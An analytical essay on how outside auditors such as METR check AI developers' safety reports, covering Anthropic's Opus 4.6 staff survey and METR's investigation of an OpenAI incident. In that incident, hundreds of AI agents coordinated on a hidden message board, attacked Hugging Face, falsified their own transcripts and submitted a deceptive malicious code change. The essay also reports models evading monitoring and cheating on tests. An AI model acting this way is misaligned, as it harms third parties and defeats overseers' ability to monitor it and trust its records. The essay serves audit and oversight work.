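METR did not apply these tests to information that Anthropic had given it privately and never put in the report. Its review of Anthropic's February report on automated research had the same gap. That report relied heavily on nonpublic tests, monitoring and a staff survey, but it contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, and METR did not review whether leaving the information out was appropriate. An auditor who checks only redactions will miss what the developer chose to leave out, so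 the agreement should also let the auditor comment on omissions.

Developers sometimes rewrite a report after reading the auditor's criticism. Anthropic gave METR the Opus 4.6 report on 11 February, received a draft review on 25 February and sent a revised report on 3 March. The next day, METR submitted an updated review that omitted two significant issues and six minor ones, as well as one already resolved in private correspondence. The revision presumably improved the report, but someone who read only the final versions would think METR had found fewer problems than it did.

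METR therefore also kept its initial review and explained the differences. It did the same for the February report on automated research, where METR (2026) advised readers to rely on the original review. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report didn't give enough evidence to show this. An auditor should secure the right to publish both versions before sending the first comments.

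### How working relationships affected METR's judgement

METR has been unusually frank about its dependence on the companies it examines. The Frontier Risk Report explains that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with them, and that this affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. The silent exit was one result. METR also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. Some interesting supporting details were therefore redacted without any note.

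In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and any careful author would drop a weak and marginal claim, but an auditor might hold unflattering claims to a higher standard than flattering ones. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, so it may have given less help than it could have to readers who wanted to know which company had the weakest safeguards.

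Money does not seem to explain this. METR is funded mainly by donations and accepts no funding from AI companies, though they give it significant free access to their models. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But even a well-funded evaluator needs a company's permission for access, and a company that dislikes one report can decline to take part in the next.

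The same pilot gave METR more independence than earlier arrangements had. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made only minor edits to improve accuracy or add information.

Auditors who settle the terms in advance have fewer such judgements to make under pressure. For example, a contract could require the report to state the number of redactions and the reason for each, whether or not the auditor thinks they matter. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, partly to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. They also propose a public body to oversee auditors. An auditor could also keep a private list of every claim it dropped after talking to the company, and have a colleague who has had no contact with the company review the list.

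### Legal powers

Regulators can sometimes obtain information without the developer's consent. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over the documentation the act obliges it to keep, and any further information needed to assess compliance. In its request, the Commission must specify the information, set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

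The Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 if those answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the act's timetable, these powers took effect on 2 August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet the underlying duties.

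A private auditor cannot use these powers unless appointed by the Commission. The powers can still be useful if the contract allows the auditor to give regulators an unredacted copy of the report and the list of refused requests.

American states are building a system around private auditors. Illinois's SB 315 doesn't require audits until 2028, so auditors working before then depend on the terms they can negotiate. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that the act also sets requirements for access and retention. In California, AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone unregistered from offering or conducting an AI audit, while SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verifiers. Those groups could write standard terms on scope and refusals. Virginia has only told a legislative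 commission to recommend a licensing law.

### Secrecy, security and staff time

Developers have reasonable objections to giving outsiders this much freedom. Anthropic argues that some safety information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. They suggest giving the full report to the board, executives and in some cases regulators, and a redacted version to the public.

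Auditors can also limit what their own colleagues know. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about a nonpublic model, and they refer to it by a codename.

Cotra accepts that some redactions are necessary but thinks auditors should publish as much evidence as they can. Rival companies could then copy safety methods that work, outside scientists could join the discussion, and readers could tell which evaluators were competent. An agreement might therefore make safety evidence public by default and training details secret by default. Such an agreement would not have settled the dispute over the November report, because evidence of how AI speeds up research may also help competitors speed up theirs.

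The security objection is strong, because an organisation that holds secrets from several leading developers is an obvious target. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a part that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. The safest option is to keep the records on the developer's premises. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic has given the METR team company hardware and office space, which should reduce the need to copy anything elsewhere.

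Audits also take time from people who are busy building and testing models. METR's November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff over eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If each interview took one employee an hour, plus an hour of preparation, the total would be about 30 hours, which is modest for a company of that size. Finding data, answering written questions and checking redactions probably took longer. In the sabotage review, METR asked for clarification or further information on more than two dozen points, some of which took several rounds of messages.

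A developer can reasonably ask for a cap on the hours its staff spend on the audit. The auditor should then decide how to use those hours, because a developer that chose the interviewees could use them all on the people it most wanted the auditor to meet.

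## Reading a summary against the records beneath it

An auditor cannot trace every sentence of a report back to the underlying records, even with a contractual right to ask for them, so it makes sense to start with the statements the conclusion depends on most. Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, is a useful example because outsiders can now follow it from a one-line summary down to the wording of the questionnaire.

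### The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's safety policy asks for a detailed argument about misaligned goals once a model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic used to rule out that level of ability with automated tests, but it reported in the Opus 4.6 system card that most of them could no longer do so for this model. In one test, which involved making code run faster, Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold speedup. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental setup.

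Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it plan and act). Anthropic concluded that the model fell short, but as a precaution it still wrote the detailed argument, the sabotage report that METR reviewed in March.

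In its broader risk report of February 2026, Anthropic summed up the survey in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." The sentence appears in the fourth of five rows in a table of evidence, below three sets of automated tests. A reader who sees only this summary can question the sample size and the employees' impartiality, but has no reason to doubt the count. The sample is small enough that, even if Anthropic had picked the 16 participants at random, which it did not, a unanimous "no" would be compatible with as many as about 17% of all its staff saying yes, at the 95% confidence level.

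The system card gives the result as "0 of 16" on one page and the initial answers on the next. Eleven people had called a replacement unlikely, three had called it likely with improvements, and two had thought it already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not called it unlikely, and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

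With these numbers, METR could object in March that "0 of 16" somewhat overstated the result, and that the five might have felt pressure to change their answers. It called this a minor issue, a grade below "significant" and "critical" that means the issue is very unlikely to change a report's main conclusion. Readers without METR's access could raise the same objection. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, pointed to the 11 initial answers and the potential for groupthink and social pressure.

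Anthropic had a reason to ask again, because several of the five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with their first, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. But Anthropic followed up only with people who had given a worrying answer, so the follow-up could lower but not raise the number of affirmative answers. Asking everyone the same clarifying question would have taken 11 more short conversations.

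For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and details of the follow-up. Anthropic also revealed in correspondence that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic's explanation was that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) objected that the summary counted a missing response as a negative one, and rated the issue significant. An accurate summary would have reported that 15 people put the chance below 50%, four of them after a follow-up, and that one gave no direct answer.

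A bigger problem was that the lowest answer on the questionnaire was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was one in a thousand, so even a unanimous result would have been weak support for calling the risk very low. Anthropic had mentioned the 50% threshold in both public documents, but did not say that staff had no way to give a lower figure. METR graded this issue significant too.

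METR also thought the survey's wording might have nudged people towards reassuring answers. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model needed ASL-4 safeguards, the next level up in its policy. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. The survey also asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, but the risk report left out the word "modest", so staff had ruled out slightly less than the report implied. METR graded both the survey's wording and the report's omission as minor issues.

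METR has run randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity, and they made it sceptical that people can judge such effects on their own work. It especially doubted that people could judge the upper limits of a model they had barely used. This objection, which METR graded significant, would apply even to a well-designed questionnaire.

METR received only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but the original messages would have been better evidence.

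METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It relied substantially on its own tests and on the model's months of public use without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. With only the original risk report, METR would probably have disagreed. Someone deciding in February whether to release the model would not have had those months of public use as evidence.

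The extra detail also helped Anthropic. The company told METR about its analysis of how staff used the model, its results on a capability index and examples of the model's mistakes. METR considered this meaningful evidence that the risk was lower, though not enough by itself. It also found Anthropic's summaries of the survey and of the pace of model improvement generally consistent with what it learned privately.

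### Tracing a claim to its records

To decide which claims to trace, an auditor can work backwards from the conclusion. For Opus 4.6, the argument has four steps:

1. The risk is very low because the model cannot fully automate research in any key field.
2. It cannot do so in any field because it cannot do so in AI research, which Anthropic treats as an early indicator for the rest.
3. It cannot automate AI research because it cannot replace even an entry-level researcher.
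4. It cannot replace an entry-level researcher because 16 employees did not think it could.

METR had significant issues with three of these steps. The first does not follow, because AI could greatly speed up research while humans still set its direction. Anthropic gave no explicit argument for the second, although METR thought it was probably correct. Only the third seems safe, since a model that cannot do the junior job could hardly do everyone's. The fourth depends on the survey.

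For each step that rests on data, the auditor can request:

- the exact wording of the question or test, including the answers it allowed
- the full distribution of results, before any corrections
- the people, test runs or model versions left out, and the reasons
- any later change to the results or to the summary, with its date and author

These requests work for automated tests as well as surveys. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* argued that the company's training tasks did not encourage Opus 4.6 to seek power. Anthropic had asked an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, to score every task from 0 (no concern) to 100 (highly concerning). The model failed to score a "small minority" of tasks, and none of the rest scored above 18.

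Anthropic had published the wording of its prompt, and METR suggested that the prompt should ask more explicitly what each task's scoring encouraged. The public report gives only the highest score, so a reader cannot tell whether most tasks scored 2 or 17. Anthropic told METR privately that the small minority of tasks without a score was 4%. If there were 1,000 tasks, that would be 40, and a single bad one could matter. Anthropic had done a basic human review to check that the unscored tasks did not look more worrying than the rest. METR lowered the issue from significant to minor because of this and some further results.

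The survey shows why an auditor should ask what was left out even when nobody is hiding anything. Earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models, but this time the company deliberately included people from general research and maintenance roles. Either choice is defensible, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, while others may not know the model well enough to judge it. But the change makes the surveys harder to compare. The median staff estimate was that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 100%. Anthropic described this as more modest than in previous surveys, and the change in who answered could explain some or all of the difference. Some respondents had also used earlier snapshots of the model. METR recommended that future reports describe what access participants had and for how long.

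Corrections can make comparisons misleading too. In April 2026, Anthropic published the results of a similar survey about a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. One of 18 participants thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance with three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that a clarifying conversation would lower these numbers, as it had before, but did not hold one. The first answers for the two models were similar, at 31% and 28%, but the headline results rose from none of 16 to five of 18 because only the earlier results had been corrected. Comparing the first answers is fairer, although the answer options may have differed.

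A summary sometimes rests on a judgement that the records don't fully document. Anthropic's main reason for deciding that Mythos Preview could not yet transform its research was the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes such determinations under its policy. The company acknowledged that the basis for this judgement was hard to set out, but it published several examples of the model's failures, which Claude found by searching internal reports and people then checked. An auditor could ask to see every report that search returned, and run a second search for cases where the model did a researcher's job well.

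Tracing a claim this far is slow. Anthropic gave METR the supplementary material on 6 March and received the finished reviews on 27 April, more than seven weeks later, for a section of about five pages. Few auditors could do this for every claim, so a sensible rule is to start with the step that has the weakest evidence and would do the most damage if wrong, and to stop when more records could no longer change the conclusion. METR seems to have done something like this, explaining that without outside evidence about Opus 4.6 it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more.

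### Anthropic's claims and METR's claims

METR organised its March review around the sabotage report's own structure. Anthropic had made four general claims:

- its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals
- its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6
- the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests
- the model's limited abilities make ambitious sabotage very difficult

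One of the report's eight pathways to catastrophe was a model poisoning its successors' training data. METR gave a verdict on every claim and pathway, and listed its objections under the same headings or under headings from other parts of the report.

In the May review, METR chose five claims that it considered central to the argument, although Anthropic had not highlighted them. This let METR separate two consecutive sentences that are easy to read as one. METR agreed with Anthropic's belief that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research, but was uncertain whether this was enough to consider the risk low for the time being.

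The survey also got much more attention in May than in March. In March, METR cited it in one of its two main objections, but only one of the 23 listed issues concerned it. In May, seven of the nine issues in the original review did. The automated research section depended more heavily on the survey than the sabotage report did, and METR had since received the questionnaire, so the choice of claims probably wasn't the main cause of the increase.

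A tally of the March issues gives a rough idea of how far METR looked beyond what Anthropic had written. An issue counts as a response if METR disputed one of Anthropic's statements or asked for better support for it, and as an omission if METR raised a possibility, measurement or criterion that it found missing from the report.

| Type of issue in the March review | Significant | Minor | Total |
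|---|---|---|---|
| Response to something Anthropic wrote | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Omission | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Someone else might sort a few of these issues differently. METR complained that the reasoning behind two sentences was not spelled out, and said that Anthropic needed to investigate how often the model recognised tests as artificial. Counting those three issues as omissions would raise the number of omissions to nine. Either way, most of the issues were responses, as expected in a review of a document. Omissions made up half of the significant issues but only two of the 15 minor ones, perhaps because a reviewer mentions a gap only when it seems important.

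METR identified omissions and raised other points that a reviewer with only Anthropic's report could not have. It noticed the missing assumption about other developers' use of Claude because Anthropic had included that assumption in 2025. It asked for direct tests of how well the model could reason without revealing its thoughts, partly because its own preliminary experiments suggested that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring when its written reasoning was switched off. Many of METR's responses also drew on outside evidence, including its finding of 19 test runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in identical ways.

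Only one of the nine issues in the original May review was an omission by the same definition. That omission was the possibility that AI could dramatically speed up research before fully automating it. So there is no sign that choosing its own claims made METR better at finding omissions, though the numbers are very small and all five claims still came from Anthropic's text.

### Concerns that extra detail removed

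Two of the issues METR removed after Anthropic revised the sabotage report were significant. METR had objected that Anthropic considered dangerous goals mainly as a product of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, although they could plausibly arise in other stages of training. It had also asked Anthropic to state in testable terms which abilities a model would need for sabotage.

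Anthropic had already resolved three of METR's other concerns in private. METR asked whether models reasoned openly about cheating on one set of impossible tasks, and Anthropic replied that they generally did. Anthropic also explained why Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models, and confirmed that the model had done badly on a test of rare, deliberate failures. The original report gave no score for this test because Anthropic doubted that it had got the model's best performance. Anthropic then added information about the test to the revised report. The other two answers stayed private, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement that they were satisfactory.

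Details can also raise new doubts. Anthropic told METR that its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could secretly complete a suspicious side task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

In May, METR dropped two issues from its updated review without any new evidence, because it expected Anthropic to mention the employee who never directly answered and to add the word "modest". These changes would make the summary accurate, but readers would learn nothing more about what Opus 4.6 can do. Conversely, thezvi (2026) complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August report essentially concedes objections at several points without changing its conclusions.

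Counts of issues before and after a revision are therefore hard to interpret. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the number of issues fell from 23 to 12 between versions, but some of the 12 were new. Auditors could make these counts more useful by recording whether the developer resolved each issue by supplying evidence, weakening the claim or deleting it.

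### Estimating what reviewers missed

A tally includes only what reviewers noticed and chose to report. If a topic is missing, they may have examined it and been satisfied, or they may never have thought of it. For example, Anthropic's 2025 report listed nine pathways to catastrophe, including a model sabotaging the company through leaks. The 2026 report listed eight and left that one out. None of METR's 23 issues concerns the change, so the tally doesn't show whether METR considered it. Anthropic may have had a good reason for dropping the pathway, since METR had agreed in 2025 that it added little risk.

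Ecologists have a way to estimate how many animals they did not see. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then catch some more and see how many have marks. If the second catch contains few marked fish, the lake probably holds many that nobody has caught. Two reviewers working separately can do the same with problems in a report, using the formula

estimated total = (number the first found × number the second found) ÷ number both found

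The method works only if one reviewer finding a problem doesn't make the other reviewer more likely to find it too. A developer's summary can break this condition by drawing both reviewers to the same places.

Suppose a system has 40 problems, 20 of them in areas the developer's summary mentions. A reviewer who reads the summary has an 80% chance of finding each of those 20 and a 5% chance of finding each of the others. A reviewer who works without the summary has a 42.5% chance of finding each of the 40. Both find 17 problems on average.

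| Reviewers | Found by both, on average | Found by at least one, on average | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read the summary | 12.9 | 21.1 | 22 |
| Only one reads the summary | 7.2 | 26.8 | 40 |

When both reviewers read the summary, they seem to have found almost every problem but have missed nearly half. If one reviewer works without the summary, the two find more problems between them and get a realistic estimate of how many remain. In a real audit, the estimate would still tend to be too low, because some problems are harder for everyone to find, whatever they have read.

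## Testing whether the records supplied are complete

Comparing two reviewers' findings helps to estimate how many problems they missed in the records they had, but not how many were in records that neither received. To find out whether records are missing, an auditor needs a completeness test, which checks whether the records supplied include everything they should. A detailed public example comes from August 2026, when three outside investigators found partway through their work that they had records of only about 30% of the activity they were investigating.

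The month before, OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of two AI models on a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on one task, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of those attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and how the investigators reconstructed it. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, joined them as a contractor.

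### Seven questions and six days

On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the ExploitGym tasks had contributed to the behaviour. The first six resemble questions METR had recently proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

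The agreement excluded three other topics from METR's proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the company's own investigation and planned remedies.

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records the investigators read were from 7 July or later. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigators could not examine either. OpenAI said it chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day, which Hugging Face's account and the investigators' analysis both supported. Confirming OpenAI's reason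 for the start date was outside the investigation's scope.

The original plan was for two days on site, but the investigators spent six there over three visits. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but not retrieve it themselves, and they could not query the main model, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it either. OpenAI gave the investigators free credits for its other models, and they used about $400,000 worth.

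OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except the high-level scope and terms. It also allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the others. They say that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning. It also supplied about 150,000 reconstructed entries from the message board. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts. Late on the last day, they received an archive of 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had shared.

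By then they could describe some of the agents' behaviour, but they warned in their draft that they could not draw confident conclusions. They did not know how OpenAI had put the transcripts together or how much was missing. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data, but said they were willing to continue with the existing records if the report clearly described the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing records because assembling everything would have taken substantially longer, and invited them back.

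On their second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators learned that OpenAI had selected the roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. That is a reasonable way to find out how someone broke in, but it could easily miss agents that mainly organised others or passed on information, and the investigators had been asked about collaboration as well as the attack.

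They used the extra time to estimate when each action took place, decode shared files, sort the messages by type and begin tracing each message to the agents that wrote and read it. Afterwards, they better understood how the agents reasoned about ethical limits, but were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was.

For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI used a much simpler rule. It searched for every ExploitGym transcript from the two models between 7 and 13 July that contained the message board's location and the prefix agents used for messages. The search found 1,196 transcripts. Some were already in the earlier set, so the combined total was about 1,300.

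The investigators could now tell who wrote almost any message, which changed their account considerably. They found that the agents had divided their work into several large projects, and that one agent had sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. They had previously mistaken part of that agent's name, PHASEONE, for a project stage. They also found clear evidence that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, though every case they found was a small and obvious test.

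Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that the investigators did not reach a decent understanding of many of these points until the final day of the last visit. A report based on the two days originally planned would have included none of them.

### Tracing messages to their authors

Nobody could have found the gap by reading the 285 transcripts more carefully, because transcripts do not show how many others exist. The investigators needed a second set of records that should match the first. They used the message archive, since every message on the board must have had an author. They could draw messages at random, look for each author among the transcripts, and use the share they found to estimate how much of the activity the transcripts covered.

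Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages, leaving out file fragments, and had an AI tool search for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the tool found the agent for three of them (20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 48% because there were so few messages). OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found the agent for six of the same 15 (40%, with an interval of about 16% to 68%).

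In a larger repeat of the test, OpenAI drew 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were very clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those. It estimated the true coverage at roughly 30%, because its search had probably missed some authors. With 300 messages, the margin of error was only about five percentage points either way, so most of the activity was almost certainly missing. Even if all 285 transcripts had come from agents that joined the attack, they would have covered only 41% of the 700 attackers in the final count.

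The investigators repeated the test on the final set with 100 new messages. This time the tool traced 93 of them to the exact actions that wrote them. For another six, it found only an agent that had probably written the message or a script that had probably produced it. It found no author for the remaining one.

The transcripts seem to include nearly all the agents responsible for the messages. Wijk and colleagues estimated that these agents account for well over 95% of activity on the board. But many transcripts were incomplete because they ended early or a reset had erased part of the record, so the investigators estimated that they had records of a bit over 90% of the activity. A separate calculation suggested that resets alone had erased about 3–4%.

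With 99 out of 100 sampled messages traceable, the 95% confidence interval for the true share starts at about 94.6%, so the sample gives less certainty than "well over 95%" might suggest. The final test also covered messages on every subject, whereas the earlier figures of 20%, 40% and 30% covered only messages about the attack. The improvement was clearly large, but subtracting an earlier figure from the final one would not measure it exactly.

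Publishing the detailed results also lets readers check the arithmetic. The table that breaks down the six partly traced messages lists seven, possibly because it counts a message from an automated script twice. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, but readers couldn't have found it if they had been told only that the transcripts were nearly complete.

### How many items to draw

An auditor can work out in advance how large a sample to take. Suppose a share q of the items on a list is missing from the records supplied. One random draw has a 1 − q chance of landing on an item that is there. If the auditor draws n items, the chance that all of them are there is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of drawing at least one missing item is

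1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 5% of the items are missing, 60 draws give a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

| Share missing | Chance that 60 draws include a missing item | Chance that 100 draws include a missing item | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 14 |
| 5% | 95% | 99% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 10% | 2,995 |

An auditor who draws 60 items and finds them all can be fairly confident that less than 5% of the list is missing. The size of the list hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it, so 60 draws are about as informative for 7 million messages as for 70,000.

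The formula treats all items as equally important, which they rarely are. In the invented case from the first section, a developer left out one test that used longer conversations. If the developer's computers had logged 400 test runs and only that one was missing from the file, a sample of 60 would include it 15% of the time. Having a script compare all 400 log entries with the file would be better. Sampling makes sense when each check takes a lot of work, as it did for METR, which could have to search more than a thousand very long transcripts to trace a single message.

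The auditor also has to decide what to sample. METR sampled messages, so an agent that had written 500 was 500 times as likely to be selected as an agent that had written one, and an agent that had only read the board could not be selected. Sampling from OpenAI's list of launched agents would have given each agent an equal chance. It could also have tested whether any agents took part in the attack without using the board, which neither the message sample nor OpenAI's search for transcripts could establish.

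### When one company supplies both sets of records

METR's test compared two sets of records, but OpenAI supplied both. The test would not detect missing messages if the transcripts of the agents that wrote them were also missing. For example, if agents wrote 1,000 messages and a developer removed 100 of them along with those agents' transcripts, an auditor could trace all of the remaining 900 and conclude that nothing was missing.

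OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no evidence to the contrary. They also checked whether the archive had gaps. It came from a store of about 20 million entries, and they worked directly with only the 1.2 million that began with the agents' usual message prefix. They examined the rest with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that it did not look like deliberate communication.

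Some gaps remained. Agents had also communicated elsewhere, and OpenAI estimated that the archive held at least 95% of the messages they had exchanged through the same software, which the investigators considered plausible but did not check carefully. By the time OpenAI collected the archive on 20 July, agents had gained enough access that deleting messages was relatively feasible. The investigators saw failed attempts at deletion but no successful ones, and thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the archive.

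An outside record would have been better, and one existed in this case. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. An auditor could sample 60 of these and look for each one in OpenAI's transcripts. OpenAI could not have removed anything from Hugging Face's logs. Most audits have no victim with its own records, but an auditor might sometimes be able to use a cloud provider's bills or a customer's usage data instead.

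OpenAI deserves credit for widening access so much. It invited the investigators back twice at an unusually busy time, gave them far more data than they first had, and raised the limit on how fast they could analyse it from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. (Tokens are the word fragments that models process.) It also repeated an unflattering test with a larger sample, confirmed that most of the activity was missing, and then supplied data that filled most of the gap. METR's draft had warned about the missing data, and the warning seems to have helped, since OpenAI arranged the third visit to deal with the problem.

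The scope did not widen in the same way. The dates and the seven questions stayed the same, and readers commenting on LessWrong's post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to both. One argued that nobody should call the report independent when OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to invite METR again. Another pointed out that OpenAI had at least let the investigators return for more information. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that, as with the Frontier Risk Report, they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to keep developers willing to invite outsiders. The completeness test only makes it less likely that OpenAI's selection of transcripts distorted the answers to the questions it had agreed to, and does not settle how independent the report was.

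### Errors by the analysis tools

Nearly all the transcripts were available, but many ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million, the whole set contained about two billion words, and one person reading full time would need about 65 years to finish it.

The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. It wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which they could only spot-check. According to Wijk and colleagues, it made several errors that they did not catch for some time. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and it once invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

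Some of the tool's errors made the agents look better than they were. One agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the tool's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy of the model review the case, it suggested that the first copy might have overstated the problem. The investigators found no specific evidence that the model was misleading them on purpose, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it were.

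Small changes in a question could also produce very different answers. With a narrow definition, the tool found that at least 20% of agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

The falsified transcripts show that a tool can miss something even when the records contain it. On the first visit, the investigators had the tool look for deception in 10 to 30 transcripts. If 7% of the transcripts available then were falsified, a random sample of 30 would have had an 89% chance of including at least one falsified one, and a sample of 10 would have had a 52% chance. But the investigators did not learn about the falsification until the third visit. Even the later search that found 96 cases missed at least one that they had identified another way.

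An auditor can measure how often a tool is wrong when the correct answers are known. The investigators tested their estimates of when each action took place by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from the times around it. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours, and the test mostly covered stretches where known times were close together. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates roughly matched them.

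The same approach could work for behaviour. Suppose people read 200 randomly chosen transcript excerpts and find 30 cases of deception, and the tool finds 24 of them. Its hit rate is then about 80%, so if it correctly identifies 96 cases in the full set, the true number is probably closer to 120. Reading the excerpts takes time, and the people may miss cases too, but the auditor would have some idea of how many the tool had missed.

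A model from another company would provide a further check, because two copies of the same model are likely to have the same blind spots. Several commenters on LessWrong asked whether the investigators could have used other companies' models, but the report does not address this.

Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" and described the tools' output as often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Semafor treated the investigation as a test of whether people can rely on AI to counter rogue AI, and concluded that the idea had fallen short. However, the investigators could not have covered this much material in six days without AI. The tools seem to have been more useful for narrow searches than for broad summaries. Someone can open the transcript to check whether a tool has found the action that wrote a message, but it is much harder to check a claim that hundreds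 of agents rarely tried to deceive people.

The completeness test depended on these tools, so it could be wrong in either direction. The records look less complete than they are if a tool misses an author, as when METR found three authors and OpenAI found six, and more complete if it names the wrong one. An auditor could check for wrong matches by having a person confirm 20 chosen at random.

### OpenAI's own report

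OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune that OpenAI's was 37 pages long and METR's was 91. The reports cover different subjects, so neither can replace the other.

| | OpenAI's report | METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to July, plus later remedies | Mostly 7–13 July |
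| Main subject | Security failures, the company's response, training and remedies | The agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration |
| Number of agents | Not given | About 1,200 on the board and 700 in the attack |
| Agents' main aim | Finding solutions to their tasks | Learning how the automatic scorer worked |
| Estimate of missing records | None | A little under 10% of activity on the board |

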